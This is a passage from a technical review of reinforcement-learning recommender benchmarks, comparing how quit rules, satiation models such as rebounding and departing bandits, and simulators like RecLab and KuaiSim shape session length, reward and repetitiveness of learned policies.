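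Session lengths differ between policies, so the number of rounds cannot have been fixed. The results also suggest that the policies could repeat videos. The next table gives results for KuaiRec, where sessions last at most 30 rounds. PG (policy gradient), PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic) adjust the probability of each recommendation directly. DQN (deep Q-network) and C51 estimate the long-term value of each video and favour the highest. DORL is A2C with the adjusted reward described earlier. The number of videos is based on the usual definition of coverage, which is the share of the 3,327 test videos that a policy recommends. This is an assumption, because the paper's description is vaguer.

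| Policy | Coverage | Implied number of videos | Rounds | Reward per round | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG | 0.0015 | 5 | 29.9 | 0.633 | 18.9 |
| PPO | 0.0015 | 5 | 30.0 | 0.636 | 19.1 |
| A2C | 0.0020 | 7 | 29.9 | 0.844 | 25.2 |
| DORL | 0.0021 | 7 | 29.9 | 0.753 | 22.5 |
| DQN | 0.0505 | 168 | 15.9 | 0.794 | 12.7 |
| C51 | 0.1027 | 342 | 14.2 | 0.815 | 11.6 |

A session of 30 rounds without repeats needs 30 different videos, or a coverage of at least 0.009. PG and PPO are far below that. Both policies probably found five videos with no tags in common and played them in a loop, so that each appeared six times in a session. Five is the fewest videos that can keep a user from quitting when the window is four, as it is in the DORL paper.

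PG probably showed the same five videos to everyone. DQN's coverage corresponds to 168 videos, too many for a session of 16 rounds, so the measure must pool many sessions. If PG had chosen a different five for each user, its pooled coverage would have been much higher.

This is also the best evidence that exits were part of training. If training sessions had always run to 30 rounds with repeats allowed, PG would have earned the most reward by repeating a single favourite, and the user would then have quit in the second round of the test. Random exploration can't explain the result either, because a random policy would soon repeat a category by chance.

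The quit rule gave these policies far higher totals than DQN and C51, which recommended many more videos. The library's diversity score barely reflects this difference, at 0.827 for PG and 0.898 for DQN, and Yu and colleagues conclude that all the methods perform similarly on diversity. The KuaiRec reward doesn't reflect it either, because a video earns the same watching ratio on its sixth showing as on its first.

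Plain A2C also collected more reward than DORL here. So DORL's bonus for variety in the logs was unnecessary for keeping the user to the end, at least late in training. (These figures average the last quarter of 100 training epochs, while the DORL paper averages all 200.)

### The same ratings with and without exits

The closest we have to a controlled comparison is between two papers that test the same methods on Coat, a set of shopping ratings by 290 users for 300 products. Both set a maximum of 30 rounds, but users often left early in the EasyRL4Rec experiments and never did in *ROLeR*.

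| Method | Rounds, EasyRL4Rec | Reward per round | Total | Rounds, ROLeR | Reward per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 4.1 | 2.36 | 9.6 | 30 | 2.29 | 68.8 |
| CQL | 10.3 | 2.27 | 23.4 | 30 | 2.30 | 69.0 |
| SQN | 11.5 | 2.31 | 26.6 | 30 | 2.42 | 72.6 |
| CRR | 13.0 | 2.23 | 29.0 | 30 | 2.25 | 67.4 |
| DORL | 29.6 | 2.60 | 77.0 | 30 | 2.38 | 71.4 |

DORL's total reward is eight times BCQ's when users can quit but only 4 percent higher when they can't, and in the second case SQN beats DORL. Among the four methods trained on logs, CRR ranks first when users can quit and last when they can't. Rewards per round are similar in the two experiments, so most of the difference in total reward comes from when users leave.

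The experiments aren't directly comparable because the researchers trained the policies separately, averaged over different epochs and used different models to fill in missing ratings. Repeats may explain why users left in only one of the experiments. *ROLeR* never shows an item twice, and different Coat products seldom share a category. If the EasyRL4Rec policies could repeat items, every quick repeat would match the category of the item's earlier appearance and end the session.

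Planning ahead seems to matter less when users don't leave. In the *ROLeR* results, UCB, which picks items one at a time, beats DORL on both Coat (73.7 against 71.4) and the Yahoo music ratings (66.8 against 66.4). On KuaiRec, where repetition ends sessions, UCB's total is less than a fifth of DORL's.

### Scores after DORL

Later papers raised the scores in the DORL tests mainly by predicting rewards better. *ROLeR* replaces the user model's prediction with the average response of similar users in the training log. It lowers the reward when those users are not very similar, and keeps DORL's entropy term. *DARLR* adds a second policy, the selector, which keeps changing the group of reference users during training. The average of their predicted responses becomes the recommender's reward. *Reward Balancing Revisited* uses a diffusion model, which generates a prediction by removing random noise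 in steps. It draws several predictions for each item and uses their average as the reward and their spread as the uncertainty.

DORL, ROLeR, DARLR and the reference policy were all evaluated with the same test. *Reward Balancing Revisited* uses ROLeR's setup, so its KuaiRand score should be comparable to theirs.

| Policy | KuaiRec total | Rounds | Reward per round | KuaiRand total | Rounds | Reward per round |
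|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORL | 20.49 | 26.7 | 0.767 | 11.85 | 27.6 | 0.428 |
| *ROLeR* | 33.25 | 27.0 | 1.229 | 13.46 | 29.3 | 0.457 |
| *DARLR* | 35.22 | 27.4 | 1.260 | 13.82 | 29.2 | 0.467 |
| *Reward Balancing Revisited* | not tested | – | – | 14.09 | 28.8 | 0.488 |
| Trained on the true reward | 36.75 | 23.6 | 1.560 | 14.37 | 28.6 | 0.499 |

On KuaiRec, ROLeR's reward per round is 60 percent higher than DORL's, but its sessions are only 1 percent longer. Part of the gain comes from ROLeR's session encoder and randomly initialized item vectors, with which DORL itself reached 24.4. Most of the remaining gain comes from better rewards.

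The best learned policies now come within 4 percent of the reference policy on KuaiRec and 2 percent on KuaiRand. The reference is itself a trained policy, though both *ROLeR* and *DARLR* treat it as an upper bound. On Yahoo, *Reward Balancing Revisited* reports a total of 69.2, compared with 68.9 for the reference, a difference well within the reported spread.

On KuaiRec, policies with higher scores have also recommended more items from the dominant categories, and the quit rule does not prevent this. MCD rises from 0.379 for DORL to 0.444 for ROLeR, 0.487 for DARLR and 0.559 for the reference policy.

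An ablation in *DARLR* shows a form of exploitation that has little to do with repetition. When the selector's only reward was the predicted satisfaction with the recommendation, the total on KuaiRec fell from 35.2 to 13.5. Adding a reward for choosing reference users who resemble the actual user brought it back to 34.2. The paper attributes the drop to the difficulty of judging the selector's choices from logs. Part of that difficulty is likely that the selector could raise the predicted reward by choosing people who enjoy the recommended video, whether or not the actual user would. A quit rule based on categories can't detect this.

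### A penalty that removes one round

*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* uses a milder penalty. Its policies recommend lists of six items, and a session can last up to 20 rounds. The session loses one round whenever two consecutive lists contain items from the same category. The researchers tuned all the methods in the simulated environments, so the policies were probably trained with this penalty.

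A policy lasts 11 rounds if each of its lists shares a category with the one before. The first list uses one round of the allowance and each of the next nine uses two, which leaves one round for an eleventh list. On KuaiRec, one baseline lasted exactly 11.000 rounds with no variation, and most of the others lasted between 11 and 12. These policies had apparently learned almost nothing about avoiding the penalty, so including a rule in training doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn from it.

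Discounting may be one reason, since the paper sets the discount factor at 0.9 for PG and A2C. If a policy repeats a category in round 2 but nowhere else, it loses round 20, 18 rounds later. With a reward of about 0.7 per round, the discounted loss is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.7, or roughly 0.1, so repeating the category is worthwhile whenever it raises the immediate reward by more than that. Under the DORL rule, the same repeat would end the session at once.

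In LERL, the paper's own method, a language model chooses the categories and a PPO policy chooses items within them. After each session, the language model reviews the categories shown, the rewards and the session length, and writes advice for later sessions. On KuaiRec, LERL's sessions lasted 16.4 rounds and earned a total reward of 10.5, against 13.1 rounds and 9.2 for the next best method. Its reward per round was lower (0.637 against 0.710), so its lead came from longer sessions. Because the advice draws on the length of past sessions, LERL can learn what this particular simulator penalizes.

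Two categories are enough to avoid the penalty entirely. A policy that alternated lists of six dance videos with lists of six cooking videos would get all 20 rounds.

### Inferring the rule

The experiment in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* is designed to learn the quit rule. The paper uses a language model to explain which earlier events led to an outcome. In its KuaiRand environment, a hidden rule ends the session when a new video's tags overlap with those of earlier ones. The researchers turned the model's explanations into a rule and used it to block recommendations that seemed likely to drive the user away. They compared four policies with the same reward models and training setup.

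| Policy | Total reward | Rounds | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C with no blocking | 3.77 | 8.1 | 0.467 |
| Inferred rule, last five videos | 6.74 | 12.3 | 0.546 |
| Inferred rule, whole session | 13.25 | 30.0 | 0.442 |
| Blocking by the true rule | 15.65 | – | – |

Blocking by the inferred rule over the whole session multiplied the total reward by 3.5, while the reward per round fell by 5 percent. The policy became no better at choosing videos the user likes, so the entire gain came from longer sessions. The total of 15.65 can't be compared directly with the KuaiRand scores in the DORL tests, because the environment was set up differently.

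Users still quit after about 12 rounds with the rule for the last five videos, so the hidden rule probably covers more than five videos or has some other feature that the inferred rule missed. Plain A2C did much worse here than in the EasyRL4Rec experiments on KuaiRec, where it kept users for nearly the full 30 rounds. A longer window would also help explain this, since a policy has to find more compatible categories before it benefits from a long session.

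### Rotating through the window

With a window of four, a policy that repeats the same five categories in order never triggers an exit. For a window of N, the policy needs N + 1 categories with no tags in common, so a window of 10 requires 11. KuaiRec and KuaiRand both have many more than 11 categories.

For a user with static interests, this rotation is the best possible policy. The next table uses an invented user whose interest is 0.90 in the favourite category and falls by 0.05 with each category after that, to 0.40 in the eleventh. Every video has one tag, the policy may repeat videos, and sessions last at most 30 rounds.

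| Policy | No exits | Window of 1 | Window of 4 | Window of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite category only | **27.0** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Top two in turn | 26.3 | **26.3** | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Top five in turn | 24.0 | 24.0 | **24.0** | 4.0 |
| Top eleven in turn | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 | **20.1** |

With a window of four, any five videos shown in a row without making the user quit must come from five different categories, so together they earn at most 4.00, the total for the user's top five categories. Thirty rounds contain six such groups, so no policy can earn more than 24.0, which is what the rotation earns.

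Each rule has a different best policy. The static user model determines which categories the policy chooses, and the window determines how many it needs. Lengthening the window from four to five would make the five-category policy lose its user in round 6. The user's enjoyment is the same in all of these columns. A policy with the top score has found the narrowest selection the rule allows, so it still exploits the user model.

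The rule can fairly be defended as a way to force variety. Rotating through five topics is still more varied than showing one, and would probably be an improvement for someone who dislikes repetition. A policy may be useful even if the rule it was trained with doesn't describe boredom correctly. The defence is weaker when repeats are allowed, because the policy can then rotate through the same five videos, one from each category.

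Researchers who only want forced variety, though, don't need reinforcement learning. They could take an ordinary recommender and block any video that shares a tag with the last four. The KuaiRec tables don't include this baseline. UCB earned 0.853 per round there, so if blocking left that average unchanged, UCB would earn 25.6 over 30 rounds, compared with 20.5 for DORL. Blocking would force UCB to recommend videos it ranks lower, and a longer session would use up its top-ranked videos. But its reward per round could fall by 20 percent before its total dropped to DORL's. ROLeR and DARLR would probably still earn more, because their predictions are much better.

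### Training and testing under different rules

None of these studies trains the same policy with and without exits and then tests both versions under rules they haven't met. Researchers could run this experiment with existing environments. They would keep the user model, learning algorithm, session encoder and maximum length the same, and change only how training sessions end:

- **Fixed length**: every session runs for 30 rounds.
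- **One rule**: the user leaves on a match within the last four videos.
- **Varied rules**: each session has a window drawn at random from 1 to 10, which the policy can't see.
- **Blocking**: sessions have a fixed length, and a filter removes videos that match the last four, in training and in testing.

Each finished policy would then be tested on users with windows of 1, 4, 5 and 10, users who never leave, and users whose chance of leaving rises gradually with each similar video. Another test could measure similarity by creator or content instead of tags, to catch policies that have learned only to rotate tags.

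The results would distinguish between explanations that the current benchmarks can't separate. If the fixed-length policy also keeps its users, something in its rewards must discourage repetition. If the policy trained on one rule does well with a window of four but loses users in round 6 with a window of five, it has learned the rule's limit. If it keeps them much longer, it has learned to vary its recommendations more generally. Training on varied rules would make it harder for a policy to learn an exact limit, although it could still treat every user as the strictest one and recommend eleven categories to everyone.

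The researchers would also need to train each version several times. Yu and colleagues fix a single random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so that others can reproduce their results exactly. With one run per method, a policy's loop of five videos could be typical of training with exits or an accident of that seed.

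## Rebounding bandits: the best policy when satiation wears off

Under a quit rule, a policy has to learn how soon it can return to a category without losing the user. Timing also matters if users tire of a category but stay, and enjoy it again after a break. Liu and colleagues work out how long a policy should wait before showing a favourite category again in a simple model of satiation, the rebounding bandit.

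### How enjoyment falls and recovers

Researchers call the options in a bandit problem arms, after the levers of slot machines. The program's only feedback is the reward of the arm it picks. For a recommender, an arm can be a category of items. The classic version assumes that an arm's average reward never changes, which means that a user's interest in a category stays constant. The best policy is then to find the best arm and keep pulling it.

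In a rebounding bandit, each arm also has a satiation level, which changes from round to round:

sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁) + zₜ₋₁

rₜ = b − λsₜ

where

- sₜ is the user's satiation with the category in round t. It is zero until the policy first shows the category.
- uₜ₋₁ is 1 if the policy showed the category in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- γ, the retention factor, is the share of satiation that survives from one round to the next. It is at least 0 and below 1, and has nothing to do with the discount factor.
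- zₜ₋₁ is random noise that averages zero.
- rₜ is the reward for showing the category in round t.
- b is the base reward, which the category earns when the user is fresh.
- λ sets how much each unit of satiation lowers the reward.

Every category has its own b, γ and λ. With γ = 0.5 and no noise, one showing adds 0.5 to the next round's satiation, 0.25 to the round after that, and so on. Under constant repetition, satiation rises in ever smaller steps towards γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 here. During a break, satiation halves every round, even if the items shown were identical. In the CIRS formula, the effect of identical items never fades within a session.

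### Dance and cooking over six rounds

Suppose a user has a base reward of 0.9 for dance videos, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8. Cooking videos always earn 0.45 because, to simplify the arithmetic, the user never tires of them (λ = 0). The table compares five policies over six rounds without noise. The greedy policy has access to the user's satiation and always shows the category with the higher reward in the current round.

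| Policy | Order (D = dance, C = cooking) | Reward in each round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance every round | D D D D D D | 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.125 | 2.175 |
| Cooking every round | C C C C C C | 0.45 each time | 2.700 |
| Greedy | D D C D C D | 0.90, 0.50, 0.45, 0.60, 0.45, 0.625 | 3.525 |
| Alternating | D C D C D C | 0.90, 0.45, 0.70, 0.45, 0.65, 0.45 | 3.600 |
| Best possible | D C C D C D | 0.90, 0.45, 0.45, 0.80, 0.45, 0.675 | 3.725 |

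A static user model would predict 5.4 for dance every round, which actually earns less than cooking every round. A developer who saw this might conclude that the user had gone off dance and drop it. But the best policy still shows dance in half of the rounds, and earns over a third more than cooking alone. (The order D C D C C D does equally well.)

The greedy policy's order differs from the best order only in round 2, where greedy gains 0.05 by choosing dance (0.50) over cooking (0.45). That extra dance video lowers the reward from dance by 0.20 in round 4 and by 0.05 in round 6, so the choice loses 0.20 overall.

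In a very long session, showing dance every third round would average a reward of 0.562 per round, compared with 0.542 for every second round and 0.549 for every fourth. The greedy policy would settle into showing dance every second round, because it returns to dance as soon as dance beats cooking, even though waiting one more round would let the reward recover further.

Greedy still comes within about 5 percent of the best total over the six rounds, while the dance-only policy falls 42 percent short. For this user, accounting for satiation at all raises the total far more than the further step of planning around it perfectly.

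### When greedy choice is enough

Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal when all categories have the same b, γ and λ and there is no noise. In that case, the policy shows every category once, in a fixed order, and then repeats the cycle. It can be followed without knowing the three values, because the category shown least recently always has the lowest satiation.

The proof swaps neighbouring choices. Suppose a policy ends with category A and then category B, although the user was less satiated with B when the policy chose A. Call the satiation levels at that point s_A and s_B. Satiation reduces the reward by λs_A in the first of these rounds and by λγs_B in the second. Showing B first would reduce it by λs_B and then by λγs_A, and this total reduction is smaller by λ(1 − γ)(s_A − s_B). The original policy therefore can't have been optimal.

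A swap earlier in a session also changes satiation in later rounds. The proof takes the last round in which the policy wasn't greedy and swaps that choice with the next one. It then either leaves the remaining rounds alone or exchanges A and B in them, depending on which of the two categories appears more often there. The total still improves in both cases.

When identical categories satiate, the best policy rotates through all of them, because a longer rotation gives each one more time to recover. A quit rule, by contrast, rewards a rotation through only as many categories as its window requires.

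When categories differ, as real ones do, the policy has to plan ahead. Finding the exact best order takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with session length. The researchers so also test a policy that plans a few rounds at a time, carries out the plan, and repeats. In the dance and cooking example, planning two rounds at a time gives the same order as greedy choice, but planning three at a time finds a best order.

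In the paper's test with five arms and 30 rounds, finding the exact solution took 1,610 seconds. With 100 rounds, the solver hadn't proved after 24 hours that it had found the best order. But in the 30-round test, planning between 1 and 15 rounds at a time took under two seconds and earned a similar total. Computation is therefore not the main obstacle to using such a model, provided we know how quickly the user tires and recovers.

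### Learning how fast a user tires

Explore-Estimate-Plan (EEP), the learning algorithm in the same paper, obtains those values by deliberately boring the user. It shows each category many times in a row, estimates the values from the falling rewards, and then plans a few rounds at a time for the rest of the session.

The estimation step is a simple regression. Call the drop from the category's first reward x. In consecutive showings without noise, each drop follows from the one before:

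next x = γx + λγ

In the example, four dance videos in a row earn 0.90, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so the drops from the first reward are 0, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70. After the first, each drop is half the previous one plus 0.40. The slope of 0.5 is γ, and dividing the constant 0.40 by the slope gives λ = 0.8. Three showings would have been enough to find both values here, but with noise the algorithm needs many more. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of showings, so halving it takes four times as many.

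For a session of T rounds, EEP uses about T^(2/3) of them for exploration. With five categories and 400 rounds, that is roughly 54 rounds, or eleven consecutive videos from each category. EEP's regret, the reward it loses compared with a better-informed planner, is at most of order K^(1/2) T^(2/3) log T for K categories, once T is large enough. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as sessions get longer, but slowly. Ignoring the logarithm, halving it takes a session eight times as long.

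The comparison is also lenient toward EEP, because the regret doesn't fully count the lasting effects of EEP's earlier choices. The session is divided into short blocks, and the informed planner starts each block with the user as EEP left them. If EEP has just shown eleven dance videos, the planner starts with a user who is sick of dance.

In simulations of 60 to 400 rounds, regret grew at close to the predicted rate, and the estimation errors shrank as predicted. The simulated users followed the model's equations exactly, so these experiments check the mathematics and the code, but they can't show whether people satiate this way.

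### Why ordinary logs are not enough

The regression needs evenly spaced showings. If a category appears every m rounds, the slope becomes γᵐ and the constant becomes λγᵐ, and the algorithm can still recover γ and λ. If the gaps vary, each pair of showings follows a different equation, and a single regression no longer fits them all. Liu and colleagues suggest that maximum likelihood, a more general fitting method, could handle uneven gaps, but they don't guarantee how much data it would need.

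Evenly spaced showings aren't enough to estimate satiation well if the gaps are long. When dance appears every fifth round, the first drop in the example is 0.025, compared with 0.40 for consecutive showings, and ordinary noise could easily hide it. In the paper's analysis for pooled sessions, an error in the fitted slope can grow by a factor of 1/γᵐ⁻¹ when converted into an error in γ, which is 16 in this case. A recommender that already varies its output well therefore produces logs that are of little use for measuring satiation.

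Deliberate exploration also helps to separate repetition from interest, which tend to rise together in logs. EEP schedules its run of dance videos in advance, regardless of the user's mood, so it is easier to attribute a falling reward to the repetition. But the videos still differ in quality. The model takes the first reward as the exact base reward, so if the first dance video is unusually good, it will overestimate satiation for every later one.

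Few services would show a user eleven dance videos in a row as an experiment. The paper's appendix offers a milder design that pools many short sessions, each with as few as three evenly spaced showings of a category. This design assumes that users start each session with no satiation left over from earlier ones and that γ and λ are the same in every session.

Public datasets rarely record the order in which a person received recommendations along with their response to each. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) collected such data in an experiment where paid participants read comics from five series and rated each one from 1 to 9. (The group includes all four rebounding-bandit researchers.) They chose comics because people read them quickly and seldom have strong preferences about them beforehand.

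The researchers randomly assigned some participants to one of two fixed sequences, which had the same number of comics from each series but in a different order. For one series, the average rating differed by 0.57 points between the two orders (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), even though the session lasted less than half an hour. Because participants didn't choose their sequence, differences in taste or scrolling speed can't easily explain this gap, though they could in the Kuaishou logs. The result is good evidence against static interest. But the order could matter because of satiation, growing familiarity or contrast with the previous comic, so the result doesn't show that enjoyment follows the rebounding model's equations.

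### When the user may leave for good

A rebounding-bandit user never leaves, however many dance videos they are shown in a row. If users can leave, the policy has to weigh an item's immediate reward against the future reward lost if the item drives the user away. Suppose a user would come back for another 100 visits, each earning 3.725, the reward from the best six-round session. An item that raises the chance of permanent departure by 0.1 percentage points then reduces expected future reward by about 0.37, more than seven times the 0.05 that the greedy policy gained by showing a second dance video.

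*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* studies permanent departure without satiation. A user clicks on a category with probability P. After a failure to click, the user leaves forever with probability Λ. The chance of leaving in any round is therefore Λ(1 − P), and a policy that always shows this category earns an average of

P / (Λ(1 − P)) clicks before the user leaves.

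Suppose a user clicks on 60 percent of dance videos and leaves after half of the ones they don't click. Showing only dance videos then keeps the user for five rounds on average and gets three clicks. If the same user clicks on 50 percent of cooking videos but leaves after only a fifth of the ones they don't click, cooking videos keep them for ten rounds and get five clicks. A policy based only on click rate would choose dance and get two fewer clicks per user.

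The paper proves that when all users are of one type, the best policy in every round is to show the category with the highest value of this formula. Exit changes which category the policy repeats, but doesn't make it better to vary the recommendations. The quit rule produces variety only because it makes users leave in response to similar recommendations.

With several types of user, switching categories may be worthwhile, as in the earlier example where the policy switched in the seventh round. Each click there makes it slightly more likely that the user is of the type that prefers the other category. At the switch, that probability is only about 44 percent, based on the published click rates. A policy that maximized only the chance of the next click would wait until the probability passed 52 percent. The best policy switches sooner because a better match also keeps the user for longer.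 Compared with never switching, this gains only on the order of 0.00001 clicks per user, because only about one user in 270 stays long enough to see the change.

Exit also affects when a policy should experiment. *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (Yang, Liu and Ying, 2022) models users who may return after ending a visit, and whose chance of leaving depends on whether they liked the last two items. Suppose a user leaves only after two disliked items in a row, and likes 90 percent of items from the best category and 70 percent from another. Trying the other category once loses an average of 2 future likes if the user liked the previous item, and 20 if they didn't. The paper's algorithm therefore tries uncertain categories after a liked item and is more cautious after a disliked one. If the model is known, the best policy is again to show one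 category forever.

EEP's exploration phase would suit such users poorly because it shows a category repeatedly regardless of their reactions, which does the most harm when they are already bored. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) describes an even harsher case, in which each user has a hidden threshold and leaves as soon as the platform crosses it. Trying to find one user's threshold then has no value, because finding it means losing the user. If the threshold were a number of similar videos, a platform could learn about it only from other users, and would lose some of them in the process. The paper also considers a "soft" version, in which a user may stay after a bad experience, so the platform can learn something useful about that user from a mistake.

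### One category under two names

The mathematical results rely on small, simplified problems. The rebounding experiments use five arms. The departing-bandit paper handles any number of categories when all users are alike, but its learning guarantee for two types of user covers only two categories and users who leave the first time they don't click. Both models assume that the designer knows the form of the equations and has to learn only the numbers in them. The rebounding model can't describe a listener who grows fonder of a song with each hearing, since λ can't be negative.

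For repetitive recommendations, the model's most serious limit is that satiation with one arm doesn't spread to others. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a diner tired of one pizzeria, who would probably avoid another too.

A policy can exploit this gap. Suppose the catalogue splits dance into "dance" and "choreography", each with the values used for dance above, and the user can't tell them apart. The model treats them as two categories that recover separately, so it predicts a total of 4.5 for alternating between them over six rounds. A greedy policy would alternate this way and never show cooking. The user would experience six dance videos in a row, for a true total of 2.175. A policy that planned all six rounds in advance would include just one cooking video, for a predicted total of 4.525. Its true total would be 3.025, below the 3.725 from the best mixture of dance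 and cooking. The policy could repeat itself like this even if the recovery equation were exactly right for each category.

Satiation can spread within a category if the model adds up exposure over similar items. *Show Me the Money* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) does this for shopping recommendations by multiplying the probability of a purchase by βᴹ, where β is between 0 and 1 and M is the user's memory of earlier recommendations from the same class of product. A recommendation made t rounds ago adds 1/t to M, whichever product in the class it was for. With β = 0.5, a user who saw one phone in the previous round and a different phone the round before has M = 1.5, so the chance of buying a third phone falls to 35 percent of its usual value. Ten rounds after a single phone recommendation, the chance is back to 93 percent of its usual value.

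This would fix the dance example only if the designer put both labels in the same class. The memory counts only items within a class, so a policy could still avoid the penalty by alternating between similar products in different classes.

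## Simulated users with patience and fatigue: RecLab, KuaiSim and language-model agents

The user in a rebounding bandit tires and recovers but never leaves, while the user under the quit rule leaves without tiring first. Other simulators let boredom or impatience build up during a session, and they differ in how much they rely on data. RecLab's boredom rule uses no data, KuaiSim learns users' responses to videos from logs, and the most recent simulators use a language model to play the user.

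### RecLab: a fixed deduction for boredom

RecLab is the simulation package released with *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* In its "topics-dynamic" environment, every item belongs to one topic, and users rate items from 1 to 5:

rating = π(k) − λ × B + noise

where

- π(k) is the user's current preference for topic k.
- B is 1 if topic k has appeared at least τ times in the last m rounds, and 0 otherwise.
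- λ is the boredom penalty.

Showing a topic also raises the user's preference for it by a small amount, a, and lowers the preferences for the other topics by the same amount in total. The researchers set all these values by hand and draw the starting preferences at random.

The equation penalizes a topic that has appeared τ times, but the researchers describe the rule in words as "more than τ times". Suppose m is 4, τ is 2, and a policy alternates between dance and cooking videos. After the opening rounds, each topic has appeared exactly twice in the last four videos. The equation then penalizes every video, while the rule as worded penalizes none.

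The penalty also stays the same however far the policy goes past the threshold. Suppose dance, cooking and travel are the only topics, and the user's preferences for them are 4.5, 4.0 and 3.5. Rotating through all three avoids the penalty and averages 4.0. Showing only dance averages 4.5 − λ once the user is bored, so rotation is better only if λ is above 0.5. But repetition also gradually raises the preference for dance to the maximum of 5, while rotation leaves all three preferences where they started. In a long session, rotation is therefore better only if λ is above 1. With a smaller λ, the policy still does best by showing only dance, even though the user gets bored.

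RecLab includes an environment with preferences fitted to real film ratings, but its simulated users don't get bored. Users in another environment do, but the researchers report no results from it. Their findings on bored users therefore come entirely from invented preferences. Users also cannot leave, so a policy loses at most λ per round to boredom.

### A click that outweighs boredom

The simulator in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* represents each user by a profile of weights over ten categories. The probability of a click is

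P(click) = σ( w × (match − 0.1n − 0.8) )

where the match between the user and the item is at most 1, n is the number of times the user has interacted with that item, w is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. Each click moves the profile a fifth of the way towards the clicked item. When five of the last ten clicks fall in one category, the simulator multiplies the user's weight for that category by 0.8 and rescales the profile. The researchers chose these numbers by hand.

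The two changes to the profile have opposite effects. A user might start with a weight of 0.8 on dance and 0.6 on everything else. A click on a video that is purely dance changes the weights to 0.84 and 0.48. Boredom then cuts 0.84 to 0.67, and rescaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 again gives 0.81 and 0.58. The user still likes dance slightly more than before the click. Without boredom, the weight would have reached 0.87, so boredom slows the growth of the taste but doesn't reverse it.

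The same thing happens at any starting weight if the user clicks every time and the videos are purely dance. The effect is weaker in the actual simulator, where items mix several categories and users don't always click. Still, the published results show no sign of mounting boredom. Users clicked on 55.6 percent of an ordinary recommender's suggestions both over the first five rounds and over all 20. But that recommender may have learned to avoid boring users, and the paper doesn't report how often boredom set in.

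Boredom with a single video is much stronger than boredom with a category. After two interactions, even a perfectly matched video has only a 50 percent chance of a click, and its appeal never recovers. A policy therefore has good reason to avoid repeating a video but little reason to avoid repeating a category. Every user stays for the full 20 rounds, whatever the policy shows.

### KuaiSim: a budget of patience

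Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *KuaiSim*, built a simulator from the KuaiRand logs that covers a user's responses, exit and return. In each round, the policy recommends a list of videos. A network reads the user's features and history and estimates how likely each response is, such as a click, a like or a comment:

P(response to video i) = match(user, i) − ρ × similarity(i, rest of the list)

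The researchers fitted the match to logged responses one video at a time, so the fit can't determine ρ, the strength of the penalty for similar videos in the same list. The reward adds 1 for each of six positive responses and subtracts 1 if the user marks the video as hated.

The user starts with a budget of patience and leaves when it falls to a threshold, which the researchers set at 1. Zhao and colleagues explain that less satisfying recommendations use up patience faster. Their published algorithm does the opposite, because it subtracts the reward from the remaining patience, so good recommendations would drive the user away. The benchmark results agree with the explanation, since policies with higher rewards had longer sessions. They closely fit a rule in which patience starts at 20 and each list uses up 2 minus its reward. (The researchers list 20 among the starting values they tried,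 while the 2 is an inference from their results.)

The next table applies that rule to a short session with invented rewards and a starting patience of 5, another of the listed values.

| Round | List | Reward | Patience used | Patience left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Varied | 1.1 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 2 | Varied | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 3 | All dance | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | Varied | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 (user leaves) |

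The session earns 3.7. With a varied list in round 3, the user would have stayed for a fifth round and the session would have earned 5.5. But a list of unrelated, dull videos that also earned 0.4 would have used up as much patience as the dance list. Repetition therefore affects exit in KuaiSim only through the reward.

### Session length and return in KuaiSim

Zhao and colleagues tested five reinforcement learning algorithms on whole sessions. SA2C adds supervised learning to A2C, which appears in earlier experiments. DDPG, TD3 and HAC choose a point in a continuous space, and the system converts that point into a list of videos. The third column below gives the session length that the inferred rule predicts from the reward alone. For A2C, for example, this is 19/(2 − 0.595) = 13.5 rounds, plus about half a round because the last list usually takes patience past the threshold.

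| Policy | Rounds | Rounds predicted from reward | Reward per round | Total reward | Different videos per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAC | 14.98 | 15.00 | 0.690 | 10.17 | 36 |
| DDPG | 14.89 | 14.94 | 0.684 | 10.09 | 21 |
| TD3 | 14.63 | 14.55 | 0.648 | 9.43 | 24 |
| SA2C | 14.34 | 14.32 | 0.625 | 8.95 | 27 |
| A2C | 14.02 | 14.02 | 0.595 | 8.39 | 27 |

Reward per round predicts session length to within a tenth of a round, so session length adds almost no information about a policy. Session length also varies little. HAC's sessions are only 7 percent longer than A2C's, whereas session lengths in the DORL tests ranged from 2 to 28 rounds.

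The last column suggests that these policies were highly repetitive. Training used batches of 64, and each list held at least five videos. If the count covers one list for each of 64 users, the policies filled at least 320 places with 21 to 36 different videos, from a catalogue of 7,551. The videos within each list were very different from each other, so the lists largely avoided the similarity penalty. Most likely, the policies learned to show nearly everyone the same small set of dissimilar videos that many people respond to.

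If that set stayed the same from round to round, users saw the same videos repeatedly, much like the five-video loop under the quit rule. The response network takes the history as input, so it could in principle predict fewer clicks on a repeated video, but such repeats hardly occur in the logs it was trained on.

After an exit, KuaiSim also simulates when the user comes back. The probability of returning the next day is

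p = b_u + 0.5r + 0.75b

where b_u is a personal term that a network computes from the user's features and history, r is the reward, and b is a general term that the researchers tuned to match logged return times. They set the two weights by hand. Users who don't return the next day have the same probability on each later day, up to a limit of ten days. With p = 0.3, for example, 30 percent return after one day and 21 percent after two.

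With RLUR, the best of the three methods, users returned after an average of 3.48 days, compared with 3.56 for TD3 and 3.57 for a simple search over settings. The best and worst methods differ by about two hours.

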